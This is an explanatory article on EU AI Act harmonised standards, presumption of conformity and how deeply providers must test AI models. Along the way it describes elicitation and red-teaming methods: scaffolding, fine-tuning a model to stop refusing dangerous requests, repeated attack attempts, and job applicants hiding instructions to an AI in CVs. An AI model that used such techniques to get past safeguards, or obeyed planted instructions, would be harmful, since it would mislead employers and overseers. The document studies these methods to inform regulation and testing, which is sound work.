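# Harmonised standards, presumption of conformity and the depth of AI testing

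## What testing depth means and how European standards work

In European Union product law, a harmonised standard is a technical document that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support a particular law. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal (called citation), authorities must presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. The EU has long regulated toys, machinery and pressure equipment this way, and is now doing the same for artificial intelligence under the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024.

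Tests of AI models are awkward to standardise because the result depends on how much effort the tester makes. A model that fails a task after a few simple requests may complete it with better tools, after extra training, or on the hundredth attempt. Testing depth is the amount of this effort, and a standard could in principle set a minimum for it.

### Why the result depends on the effort

Elicitation is the technical work of bringing out the most a model can do in a test. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, lists the basic techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Testers can prompt the model to plan or to split up a task, give it a command line or internet access, collect several answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticise each other's work. Testing with too little of this effort or skill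 is called under-elicitation, and it understates what the model can do. The gap can be large. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training computation would have.

Two of the techniques, scaffolding and fine-tuning, come up often. Scaffolding is software around a model that gives it tools or memory, or lets it work in several steps. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small set of examples to change what it does, for instance to stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

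Test-time computing is the computation a model uses to work on an answer, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Testers usually measure it in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Providers now offer it to customers as a "reasoning effort" setting (*What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, 2026), so anyone who runs a test has picked a level, knowingly or not. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, a typical published test allows about 64,000 tokens per attempt. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues allowed five million in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), because a failure under a tight limit may mean only that the model ran out of tokens.

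An attack budget is a stated limit or minimum on the resources, such as attempts, hours or money, that a tester acting as an attacker uses. The budget affects how likely the tester is to find a problem. Suppose a model gives a usable answer to a forbidden request once in fifty tries, and each try is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance per try. The tester therefore has about a 6% chance of seeing the problem with three tries and about an 87% chance with a hundred.

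A success therefore shows that the model can do the task, while a failure shows only that this much effort was insufficient, so a measured capability is a lower bound. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) credits the standard statement of this problem to METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. In one METR study, for example, staff spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and put less effort into the rest. The bound can also rise after a model's release. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation methods, points to numerous cases in which people drew out capabilities that earlier testing had missed, sometimes long after release.

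### Two laboratories and one threshold

In an invented example, a company promises extra safeguards for any model that can solve at least 20 of 40 practice hacking tasks, and two laboratories test the same model against that threshold.

At the first laboratory, one engineer spends a day writing prompts by hand and gives the model three tries at each task. The model solves 8 tasks. At the second, four people work for six weeks. They fine-tune the model on worked solutions to similar tasks, build a scaffold with a command line and a file for notes, and give it a hundred tries at each task. The model solves 27. The first laboratory honestly reports that the model is comfortably below the threshold, the second honestly reports that it is well above, and neither has made a mistake.

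A rule fixing the amount of effort would settle which of these counts as the test. The company would know when it may stop testing, and an authority could compare reports from different companies. The rule would also remove the incentive to choose the one-day test because it is cheaper and gives the more convenient answer.

It would not settle whether the required effort is enough. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a shared protocol makes results comparable but does not guarantee that testing brings out everything a model can do. For example, two laboratories can spend the same six weeks on the same poor method. How much effort is enough also depends on whom the test is meant to imitate. The AI Security Institute observes that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing. A rule modelled on a lone amateur might require only about the first laboratory's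 day of work, while one modelled on a well-funded group would have to require at least as much work as the second laboratory did.

Some companies already reason like this, without giving amounts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that scores companies' published safety policies, examines one policy that calls for elicitation resources to match those of the attackers the company has in mind, and names fine-tuning, multi-agent setups and tools. The reviewers gave it 75% on this criterion and asked for more detail, including how much compute goes into fine-tuning, which is the kind of figure a standard would have to specify.

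A rule on testing depth would have to specify several settings at once. In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues capped each run at 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, and made five runs per task in each version of the experiment. They allowed up to 999 submitted answers per run and used the same scaffold for all six models. They ran the experiment both with and without telling the model when an answer was wrong. They call this setup deliberately simple and claim only a lower bound on what the models can do. A rule that specified only the number of attempts would leave a good deal of room to test lightly.

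### The New Approach: aims in the law, detail in the standards

Whether a European standard could include any of these figures depends on how the EU divides the work of making product rules. Under what is now called the Old Approach, legislators wrote the technical specifications into the law and had to revise them regularly as technology changed. According to CEN's *The 'New Approach'*, the EU still works this way for cars, food and cosmetics.

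The Council of the European Communities' *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985) set out a different arrangement, in which legislators define only essential requirements, meaning the results a product must achieve or the dangers its maker must deal with. Standards bodies write the technical specifications, taking current technology into account. Using these specifications is voluntary, but national authorities must presume that products made to a harmonised standard conform to the law. A manufacturer who uses another method must prove that the product meets the essential requirements.

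CEN explains that essential requirements leave out technical solutions so that they stay valid as technology changes. Details that go out of date therefore end up in the standards, which is where a minimum number of attack attempts would go.

The AI Act follows the same pattern. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022, updated 2025), a guide to the process, uses Article 9 as its example. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable", and Article 8 ties that judgement to the generally acknowledged state of the art. The Act gives no method for making that judgement. A standard could describe who should make it, which estimation techniques suit which risks, and which hazards a competent provider should already know about.

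Pouget and colleagues doubt that standards for the AI Act could contain many numbers, and expect them to describe processes that rely on expert judgement. Food-safety experts can state a maximum lead content in parts per million because they have decades of experience with the same kinds of product, whereas the AI Act covers a much more varied field with no such history. This is a serious objection to a fixed testing depth, but perhaps not a decisive one, because it concerns numerical thresholds for a safe outcome. Testing depth is the effort that goes into a test, and experts might agree that fifty attempts are too few long before they agree on how much risk is acceptable.

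### From the Commission's request to citation

The main bodies here are CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical engineering. Their members are the national standards organisations of 34 countries. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence, JTC 21, to draft standards for the AI Act, among other things. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Danish standards body runs the committee's secretariat. CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts who write the drafts, and confidentiality rules forbid those experts to reveal a working draft's contents.

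A harmonised standard begins with a request from the Commission, which names the legal provisions that need support and sets a delivery date. The Commission adopted its request for the AI Act in May 2023. The request covers ten areas, of which risk management, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment are the closest to testing.

Working groups in JTC 21 then draft the text by consensus. They reuse international standards that fit the law and write new text where none fits. European Commission officials attend the meetings as observers and advisers, but the Commission says in its published answers on standardisation that they take no part in the drafting.

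The finished draft goes out to public enquiry, where companies, public authorities, consumer groups and anyone else with an interest may comment. Each national body turns the comments it receives into a national position and casts a weighted vote, as CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards* describes. Comments from different countries often conflict. The working group can look for a compromise, or it can reject some comments and risk a "no" vote later. Pouget and colleagues mention that it can also drop the disputed material and accept a standard that covers less than the Commission asked for. A clause requiring every provider to spend weeks on each test would be an obvious candidate.

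After any revision, the national bodies hold a formal vote, which lasts four weeks under the current rules. From early 2027, CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* allows a draft that passes the enquiry and needs no technical changes to go straight to publication.

The standard gets its legal effect in the EU from being cited by the Commission, not from being published by CEN and CENELEC (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026, *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*). The Commission first checks the text against its request and against the Act. Annex ZA of the standard helps by matching each clause to the legal provision it covers. If the Commission is satisfied, it adopts a legal act that cites the standard in the Official Journal.

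So far one AI Act standard, EN 18286, has completed the whole process. It sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, the internal organisation and procedures a company uses to control the quality of its products. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that the Commission cited it in October 2026. CEN and CENELEC must review every European standard within five years of publication, and may then confirm, revise or withdraw it.

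### High-risk systems and general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate sets of rules for AI systems and for the general models that underlie many of them, and the current standards cover only one set.

The Act lists certain uses of AI as high-risk because of the harm a system could do in them to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples include software that ranks job applicants and AI that performs a safety function in certain medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and moved the start of the high-risk rules to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

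A general-purpose AI model can perform many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable ones, which it calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Their duties under Article 55 include evaluating the model itself, whatever products it is used in. The rules for high-risk systems and the rules for general-purpose models can both apply to one piece of software. If a firm uses another company's model to build a tool that screens job applications, the firm is responsible for the high-risk system and the model's developer is responsible for the model.

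The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC leaves out the obligations for general-purpose models. JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's research service, adds that the standards should still work for high-risk systems that contain such models. For the models themselves, the EU has a voluntary code of practice, and the European Parliament and Council state in the 2026 amendment that such codes grant no presumption of conformity. The invented hacking test above concerns general-purpose models, as does most real work on elicitation. CEN and CENELEC are therefore developing harmonised standards, the stronger legal instrument, for high-risk systems, where testing depth has been studied less. Standards could later cover general-purpose models too, since the Commission may request them for other parts of the Act.

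A new request would still leave the drafters with a technical problem. According to Bisconti and Galisai, independent laboratories must be able to run the same test and get similar results, yet the text must leave room for attack techniques that change quickly. Specifying an exact amount of testing effort would make results easier to reproduce but make it harder to accommodate new techniques. McFadyen and colleagues found that fixed budgets can understate newer models more than older ones, and according to CEN-CENELEC, drafting a harmonised standard took over three years on average in 2024. It is therefore unclear whether a harmonised standard could fix how deeply a provider must test an AI model, and whether the figure would still be adequate by the time providers applied it.

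## What the law grants to a provider who follows a harmonised standard

If a European standard set a minimum amount of AI testing, what a provider gained by meeting it would depend mainly on Article 40(1) of the EU AI Act, *Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*. The presumption of conformity under that paragraph is available for both high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations".

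### Citation and coverage

A harmonised standard gives rise to a presumption of conformity only once it is cited in the Official Journal. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, the quality management standard, on 12 July 2026, but it took legal effect on 14 October. A provider who followed it in August had useful guidance but no presumption of conformity.

The presumption is also limited to the requirements that the standard covers, so a standard on attack testing doesn't help a provider show that its training data meets the quality requirements. Article 40(1) lets a provider conform to only part of a standard, so a company could follow just the testing clauses of a longer document and claim the presumption for the requirements those clauses cover.

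Article 40(1) also lists the parts of the Act to which a presumption can apply. For high-risk systems it names Section 2 of Chapter III, which contains technical requirements such as risk management and robustness. For general-purpose models it names Sections 2 and 3 of Chapter V, which contain the providers' duties.

The only AI Act standard cited so far, EN 18286, supports Article 17, on quality management. Article 17 is in Section 3 of the high-risk chapter, and Article 40(1) does not list that section. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, the 2025 version of its request to CEN and CENELEC, also ties the presumption to Articles 9 to 15. However, in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council added a passage to Article 40(2) that refers to a presumption for Section 3 as well, so they seem to have assumed that one was possible.

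### Who has to prove what

According to the European Commission's published answers on standardisation, the presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which must then disprove conformity. The provider still has to comply with the law itself. As Bisconti and Galisai put it, the provider can point to a shared method instead of defending its own approach line by line.

Suppose a cited standard requires providers to try each forbidden request at least fifty times. If a provider has logs showing that it did so, an authority that considers fifty attempts too few has to explain why. Without the standard, the provider would have to convince the authority that fifty was enough. A provider that cannot show it followed the standard cannot rely on the presumption of conformity.

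Annex ZA, the table that matches a standard's clauses to the law's requirements, shows how far this protection extends. If the table matches the fifty-attempt clause only to the requirement that a system resist manipulation, the provider cannot use that clause to claim that the system is accurate. Bisconti and Galisai want the match to be traceable clause by clause, and warn that a vague annex weakens the presumption and makes litigation more likely.

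In European standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. If the drafters wrote that providers "should" make fifty attempts, a provider who made only five would still conform to the standard and could claim the presumption. National delegations could easily settle on "should" as a compromise, since a recommendation is easier to agree on than a requirement.

### The duty that a testing standard would fill

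Article 55(1)(a) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" to identify and reduce systemic risks. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, and the provider must document that testing.

The article does not specify a number of attempts, an amount of staff time or a computing budget, nor does it define a standardised protocol as one from a harmonised standard. The duty has applied since August 2025, when no harmonised standard for it existed.

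The duty in the EU AI Act moves with the state of the art, so a fixed figure in a standard can become outdated. Fifty attempts might be good practice when a committee agrees on them and poor practice three years later. According to *Recital 121* in the Act's preamble, standards should provide solutions in line with the state of the art. If a cited standard fell behind, a provider could keep claiming the presumption until an authority rebutted it or the Commission changed the citation. The Act has no rule that ends the presumption automatically when the method goes out of date.

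Article 55(1)(b) separately requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A standard that covered only the testing in point (a) would give no presumption of conformity with point (b), so a provider that tested exactly as required would still have to prove that it had dealt properly with the results.

Providers can show that they meet Article 55 in several ways, with different legal effects:

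| Method | Legal effect | What the provider has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Cited harmonised standard | Presumption of conformity for the duties it covers | That it followed the standard |
| Common specification, written by the Commission | Presumption of conformity for the duties it covers | That it followed the specification |
| Code of practice | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance, without a presumption | That it keeps to the code and thereby meets its duties |
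| The provider's own method | None | That the method is an adequate alternative, which the Commission then assesses |

Providers can currently use only the code or their own method, because the Commission has not requested a standard for these duties. Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code "until a harmonised standard is published". The Act does not settle whether a first standard that covered testing but not cybersecurity would end reliance on the code for both. The sensible reading is that it would do so only for testing, since the next sentence of the Article limits the presumption to the duties that a standard covers.

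The Commission can no longer bring a code's legal effect closer to that of a standard by approving the code. *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, an overview on a Portuguese government website, describes a power to approve a code and give it general validity across the Union. The European Parliament and Council replaced the paragraph on that power in 2026, and the new version provides only for monitoring and a published assessment of whether the code is adequate.

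### A standard cannot settle whether a model poses systemic risk

Testing depth also matters before any of these duties apply, because someone must first decide whether a model poses systemic risk. Under *Article 51*, it does if it has "high impact capabilities", which are meant to be measured with appropriate technical tools, including benchmarks. The Act presumes a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk.

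A provider whose model meets the condition must notify the Commission within two weeks. The European Commission's text of *Article 52* lets the provider argue at the same time that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that this argument must rest on the model's capabilities. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission must reject arguments without enough evidence. The provider also has a motive to test lightly.

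A low score on a harmonised standard's test cannot oblige the Commission to presume that a model is outside the systemic-risk rules. The presumption in Article 40(1) refers only to Sections 2 and 3 of Chapter V, and Articles 51 and 52 are in Section 1. The paragraph on what the Commission must ask standards bodies to write refers to the same two sections. The 2026 amendment did not change Article 40(1) or Articles 51 to 55.

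A standard can therefore create a presumption that a provider has met its obligations, but not one about the model's regulatory status. A provider could still submit results from a standard's protocol, and the Commission might find them persuasive, but it would not have to presume anything from them.

A better instrument for classification is a delegated act, a binding measure the Commission adopts under a power the law gives it. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to use such acts, when necessary, to change the thresholds and to "supplement benchmarks and indicators". The Commission says in its questions and answers that it could adjust the computing threshold or add others.

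A delegated act could probably also set the testing effort behind a benchmark score. A threshold of, say, 60% on a hacking benchmark would mean little unless the act specified the number of attempts, the token limit and the scaffold. But Article 51(3) refers to benchmarks and indicators and doesn't mention test protocols, so a provider might dispute how much detail it allows.

The Commission can also amend Annex XIII by delegated act. The annex lists the criteria for designating a model, and these already include evaluations of what the model can do. As of June 2026, the Commission had not used its delegated powers under the Act, according to the Austrian regulator RTR.

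### Checks on a weak standard

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained that the drafting of AI standards was neither transparent nor accountable. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission described how it assesses a standard before citing it. The Commission can hire outside consultants to assess standards for other laws, but for the AI Act it uses its own staff, mostly from the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models.

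The staff use a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Two of its criteria are that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests should be reproducible. A numerical minimum such as "at least fifty attempts" meets both criteria better than "a sufficient number of attempts".

A less favourable criterion is that requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not a company's competence or resources. A clause requiring four skilled engineers for six weeks looks like a requirement about resources, while one requiring fifty attempts with a specified scaffold looks more like an ordinary test method, although the attempts cost money too. Drafters would therefore find it easier to set testing depth by specifying attempts and tools than by specifying staff hours or skill.

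This objection is weaker than it looks, at least for general-purpose models. The Commission has already cited EN 18286, which sets requirements for how a company organises itself, because Article 17 places a duty on the company. Article 55(1)(a) does too, so a standard supporting it would almost certainly have to cover what the company must do.

In a trial of its assessment in February 2025, the Commission had about a dozen officials review all the draft AI Act standards. They found problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were. The Commission has also rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for AI management, as a basis for the Act's quality management requirement, partly because the standard uses "risk" in a different sense.

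The Commission cannot rewrite a standard. It told the Ombudsman that it has no power to interfere with technical content if the drafters have followed the procedure and the text matches the law. If a committee agreed on ten attempts and the Commission preferred fifty, the Commission's main option would be to argue that ten does not satisfy the Act.

The Commission can cite a standard with a restriction instead of refusing to cite it. It did so in January 2025 with the EN 18031 series on the cybersecurity of internet-connected radio equipment. One restriction withholds the presumption of conformity from products that let the user choose not to set a password. The Commission could similarly restrict an AI standard, withholding the presumption from providers who never fine-tuned the model during testing. Such a restriction removes protection from part of a standard, but the committee still has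 to write any replacement for that part.

After a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can make a formal objection that it does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements, under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standardisation. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. An objection would be the obvious response if a testing minimum proved too low, but a government or the Parliament would first have to notice the problem and take up a technical question.

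The Commission can also write its own rules, called common specifications. They carry the same kind of presumption as a standard. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 41*, it must first have asked the standards bodies for a standard. Then one of the following must have happened:

- no standards body accepted the request;
- the standards did not arrive by the deadline;
- they did not comply with the request;
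- they did not deal sufficiently with fundamental rights.

In addition, the Commission must not have cited a standard for the same requirements, or expect to cite one within a reasonable period.

Under these conditions, the Commission cannot at present adopt a common specification for Article 55, because it has never requested a standard for that article. Once it has cited a standard, even one with a weak testing minimum, it apparently has to withdraw the citation before it can set its own minimum in a common specification. A provider who departs from a common specification must justify that its solution is at least equivalent. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard for the same requirements, it must repeal the specification.

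The Commission replied to the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications for high-risk systems and preferred to fill gaps with guidance. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

### What the courts have decided

The leading case is James Elliott (C-613/14), an Irish dispute over stone used under a building. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, so the Court can interpret it. If a provider and the Commission disagreed about whether a hundred near-identical prompts counted as a hundred attempts, for example, EU judges could decide.

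The Court also held that the standard did not bind the Irish court on how to establish whether the stone met the specifications in the contract. This gives limited support for using a deeper test than the one in a standard, because the ruling on that point concerned a private contract rather than an authority enforcing a regulation.

The European Commission accepts that the James Elliott judgment requires it to monitor the drafting of standards in detail and to check the result. It has since written guidance for its officials on these checks and now publishes citations in the legislation series of the Official Journal rather than as communications, as it did before.

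Public.Resource.Org (C-588/21 P) concerned access to standards, which the standards bodies normally sell. In 2024 the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing the harmonised standards in that case, because they formed part of EU law. Researchers should therefore be able to see any testing minimum in a cited AI standard. The Commission reads the ruling as applying only after citation, which excludes drafts and committee minutes. On that reading, the public enquiry is the one real opportunity for outsiders to criticise a low minimum before it takes effect.

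In a third case, Global Garden Products (T-474/15), Latvia had banned a lawnmower whose manufacturer relied on an older edition of a safety standard, and the Commission backed the ban. The General Court dismissed the manufacturer's challenge in 2017. An AI provider who kept testing to an old edition after the Commission had ended its citation would be in a similarly weak position and would have to prove compliance another way.

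### A provider passes and the authority tests harder

Suppose the Commission has cited a standard that requires ten attempts at each of 40 practice hacking tasks, with a simple scaffold and no fine-tuning. The standard's Annex ZA matches this requirement to Article 55(1)(a). A provider follows the standard exactly, finds that its model solves 12 tasks, and releases it with ordinary safeguards. The AI Office then fine-tunes the model, builds a better scaffold and makes a hundred attempts at each task. The model now solves 27, including some that would be useful in a serious attack.

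The AI Office can still run this test when a provider follows the standard. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, the office may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk without suspecting the provider of breaking a rule. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the office to request the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, these rules entered into force on 10 August 2026. The AI Office can therefore test a model in considerably more depth than the standard requires of the provider.

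The Act presumes that the provider has complied with Article 55(1)(a), and the Commission has to show otherwise. The 27 solved tasks are not enough by themselves, because the article concerns how the provider tests, and a provider can test properly and still miss something. With a lawnmower, by contrast, the law sets safety requirements for the machine, so a dangerous machine is direct evidence against the manufacturer. The Commission would probably have to show that competent testers were already fine-tuning models and making many more attempts, so that the standard's protocol no longer reflected the state of the art.

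The provider is less protected under Article 55(1)(b), because the standard in this example does not cover the duty to assess and mitigate risks. No presumption of conformity applies to that duty, so the provider has to defend its decision that ordinary safeguards were enough. It could reasonably argue that it relied on the result of the required test, but this argument would be much weaker once the AI Office had shared its own findings.

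The Commission can request some measures even without a breach. Under *Article 93*, it may request mitigation measures when its evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It may also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is necessary and appropriate. The provider's ten attempts per task are no defence against either request, because both depend on the risk the model poses. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can make any commitments the provider offers there binding.

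Article 93 is less useful for ordering better tests. Its provision on measures to comply with the law refers to Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55. The Commission could try to order further testing as one of the mitigation measures, but the text does not specify whether it may.

The presumption of conformity helps a provider most when the Commission seeks to fine it. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* puts the maximum fine at 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To fine a provider for inadequate testing, the Commission must establish an infringement that was intentional or negligent. A provider that followed a cited standard exactly has a good argument that it committed no infringement, and that any infringement was neither intentional nor negligent. It also has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary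 findings.

In an emergency, the Commission may order interim measures under the 2026 implementing regulation before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning one that appears to exist on a first look at the evidence. The presumption could make that finding harder, since a provider who met the standard appears at first to have complied with Article 55(1)(a). The Commission would do better to base the order on Article 55(1)(b).

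None of these steps changes the standard. A member state or the Parliament could object to it, and the Commission could then restrict or withdraw its citation. Until the Commission acted, another provider could make the same ten attempts per task on a new model and claim the same presumption.

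## What the standards drafted by JTC 21 say about testing

The freely available parts of JTC 21's documents set no amount of testing, such as ten attempts per task. They mostly describe processes in which each provider decides how thoroughly to test. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC calls for test methods but sets no amount either, though JTC 21 could have added one.

### What the Commission asked for

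The European Commission based its 2023 standardisation request, M/593, on a proposal for the AI Act. In 2025 it replaced that request with M/613 (*Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request*), which follows the final law and keeps the same subjects.

M/613 requires standards to include "methods for verification, validation and testing procedures" where applicable, and objectively verifiable criteria. A minimum number of attempts would fit this wording well, because an assessor can count attempts in a log. But M/613 also allows process-based specifications, so a standard that only explained how to plan a test could also fit.

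The request is more detailed about accuracy, meaning how well a system does the task it was designed for, than about resistance to attack. Standards on accuracy must require providers to choose and declare their metrics and to measure them reliably. Where justified, they must also establish tools and metrics for particular kinds of system. The passages on robustness and cybersecurity mainly require the standards to cover everything in the matching paragraph of Article 15. The robustness paragraph concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies that a system may meet in use, and the cybersecurity paragraph concerns attempts by outsiders to alter the system's use, outputs or performance. The committee therefore got the least guidance on these two areas, where testing effort matters most, because neither paragraph contains a rule on how hard a provider must try to break its own system.

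Some of the general conditions in M/613 would make a demanding minimum level of testing hard to justify. Standards must take into account the generally acknowledged state of the art, which the European Commission defines as accepted good practice based on consolidated findings, not necessarily the latest experimental research. An elicitation method that a few laboratories have only recently adopted probably wouldn't qualify. The drafters must also consider the costs to small and medium-sized companies, many of which could not afford six weeks of adversarial testing by experts for one product.

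A clause that only refers to another standard also may not claim to cover the legal requirements that the other standard addresses. For a testing clause to support a presumption of conformity, JTC 21 would therefore have to put the test method, including any figure, into its own text rather than write "test as the international standard describes".

M/613 lets the committee write specifications for a particular sector, which looks like the easier way to set a numerical minimum. A minimum of fifty prompts could suit hiring software, but it is meaningless for a medical device that takes no prompts. Experts who dealt only with hiring software could at least agree on what counts as an attempt.

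### What the Commission's researchers expected

The 2024 JRC brief, which gives its researchers' views and not an official position, is more specific about testing. The researchers warned that a document containing only guidance and recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity. They also thought many abstract, open-ended requirements would be counterproductive. For risk management, they expected providers to show that their safeguards work through testing with suitable metrics and thresholds.

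The researchers doubted that a standard could prescribe how to measure robustness for every AI system. They expected standards to help providers define their own metrics, and to define explicitly "the conditions under which robustness assessment has to be carried out". The number of attempts and the tester's tools are such conditions, so requiring a minimum testing effort would be one way to meet this expectation, although the researchers didn't propose it.

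JRC researchers thought that standards could not mandate concrete cybersecurity measures for every system in advance, because new threats and countermeasures constantly emerge. They thought standards could instead set security objectives and specify how to verify them through testing. They expected these objectives to apply mainly to the whole system, because protections for a model or a dataset may not be perfectly effective. With a hiring tool, for instance, a tester would check whether a manipulated CV changes who gets an interview, not only whether it confuses the model. Each attempt takes more work than testing the model alone, because the tester also has to get past the tool's filters and human reviewers.

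### Quality management: EN 18286

EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires a provider's quality management system to include test and validation procedures and specify how often to carry them out. The article doesn't specify how much effort those procedures must involve.

In the draft that CEN-CENELEC released for public enquiry in October 2025, the clause on verification and validation took up at most two of about 55 pages. Other clauses dealt with resources and staff competence. According to the introduction, a provider could take its size into account as long as it kept the degree of rigour that the law requires. An annex covered the selection of technical specifications and the relationship with other harmonised standards, which suggests that the committee expected providers to find their test methods in those documents. CEN-CENELEC likewise describes the final version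 as part of a suite of standards that will also cover risk management and cybersecurity.

Annex ZA ties EN 18286 to Article 17, so the presumption of conformity doesn't cover resistance to attack, which Article 15 requires. A company could have a written procedure, trained staff and perfect records for a test that consists of three prompts. An auditor might well object, but would have to base the objection on the Act or another standard.

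### Risk management: prEN 18228

JTC 21's draft on risk management, prEN 18228 (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026), went to public enquiry in May 2026. According to its scope, the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". The clause on testing takes up about four of the 70 pages and has headings on the test plan, testing in real-world conditions, and monitoring and reporting. Only the draft's opening pages are free to read, so the clause may contain more than its headings suggest.

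The public definitions suggest a process. A test plan describes the objectives of a test and "the means and schedule for achieving them". The means presumably include staff, tools and computing, so a provider would record its elicitation effort in the plan. The plan goes into the provider's risk management file, and an authority could compare it with what the provider did. However, a provider whose plan calls for only five prompts can follow it by trying five.

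The draft also defines reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a note specifies that such misuse can be intentional, which helps the case for adversarial testing. The provider of a hiring tool would have to consider applicants who hide instructions to the AI in their CVs, as well as recruiters who misread a score. It is less clear how skilled and determined an applicant the provider must consider. An applicant who copies a trick from the internet is easier to foresee than one who spends a month practising on a similar model.

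Acceptability criteria could indirectly determine part of how much testing is needed. Suppose a provider decides that hidden instructions may succeed at most once in 100 attempts. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100, the provider would need at least 299 independent attempts to bring the chance of seeing no success below 5%. If the provider makes only 50 attempts and sees no success, it can claim with the same confidence only that the rate is below about 6%.

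A standard that required this kind of statistical support would therefore set a minimum number of attempts, even if it didn't state the number. In its public definitions, CEN-CENELEC says only that a test report "may contain statistical analysis". The calculation also applies only to the attack that the provider tried, so 299 failures with a clumsy trick are very weak evidence that a clever one would fail too.

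Another heading in the draft covers testing in real-world conditions, which the draft defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. Such a trial may show how recruiters use a hiring tool, but it can't replace adversarial testing, because few of the people taking part will be trying hard to break the tool.

### Cybersecurity: prEN 18282

The draft on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, comes closest to the subject of testing depth. It also dates from May 2026, and its clause 11 deals entirely with verification and testing. The German edition of CEN-CENELEC's draft costs from €149.80, while the free sample contains only the contents list and the opening pages. The headings of clause 11 are therefore public but its requirements are not. Several of the headings in CEN-CENELEC's contents list concern choices that affect how deep a test goes:

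| Heading in clause 11 | What a requirement under it could settle |
|---|---|
| Life cycle triggers | When the provider must test, or test again |
| Identification of relevant adversarial attacks | Which kinds of attack the tester must try |
| Test design and execution | How many attempts, with what tools and computing |
| Attacker knowledge assumptions | Whether the tester can inspect the model or only use it |
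| Composite and red-team testing | Whether testers combine attacks freely, and for how long |
| Acceptance criteria | What result counts as a pass |

The clause takes up about four pages, and its sub-clauses on choosing attacks, test design, attacker knowledge and confidentiality testing all begin on the same page. That leaves too little room for a protocol as detailed as the one McFadyen and colleagues used, with its token limits, repeated runs and fixed scaffold. A numerical requirement would fit, but the clause has to work for image classifiers as well as chatbots, so it more likely requires providers to choose and justify their own test design.

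What a test assumes about the attacker's knowledge could matter as much as the number of attempts. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI*, a report from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, groups attack techniques partly by how much the tester knows about the model. A tester with the model's weights can calculate which small change to an input will mislead it, while a tester without them can only submit inputs and observe the results, which usually takes many more attempts. Requiring testers to have the weights would therefore make tests much deeper, even without a minimum number of attempts.

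Such a rule would be awkward for a company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model and has no access to the weights. The introduction to prEN 18282 lets a provider use another measure where a technique is not reasonably attainable and justify it in the technical documentation. This is sensible, but if it applies to testing, it could weaken any minimum in clause 11. A small company could argue, perhaps fairly, that 200 hours of expert attack work were not reasonably attainable.

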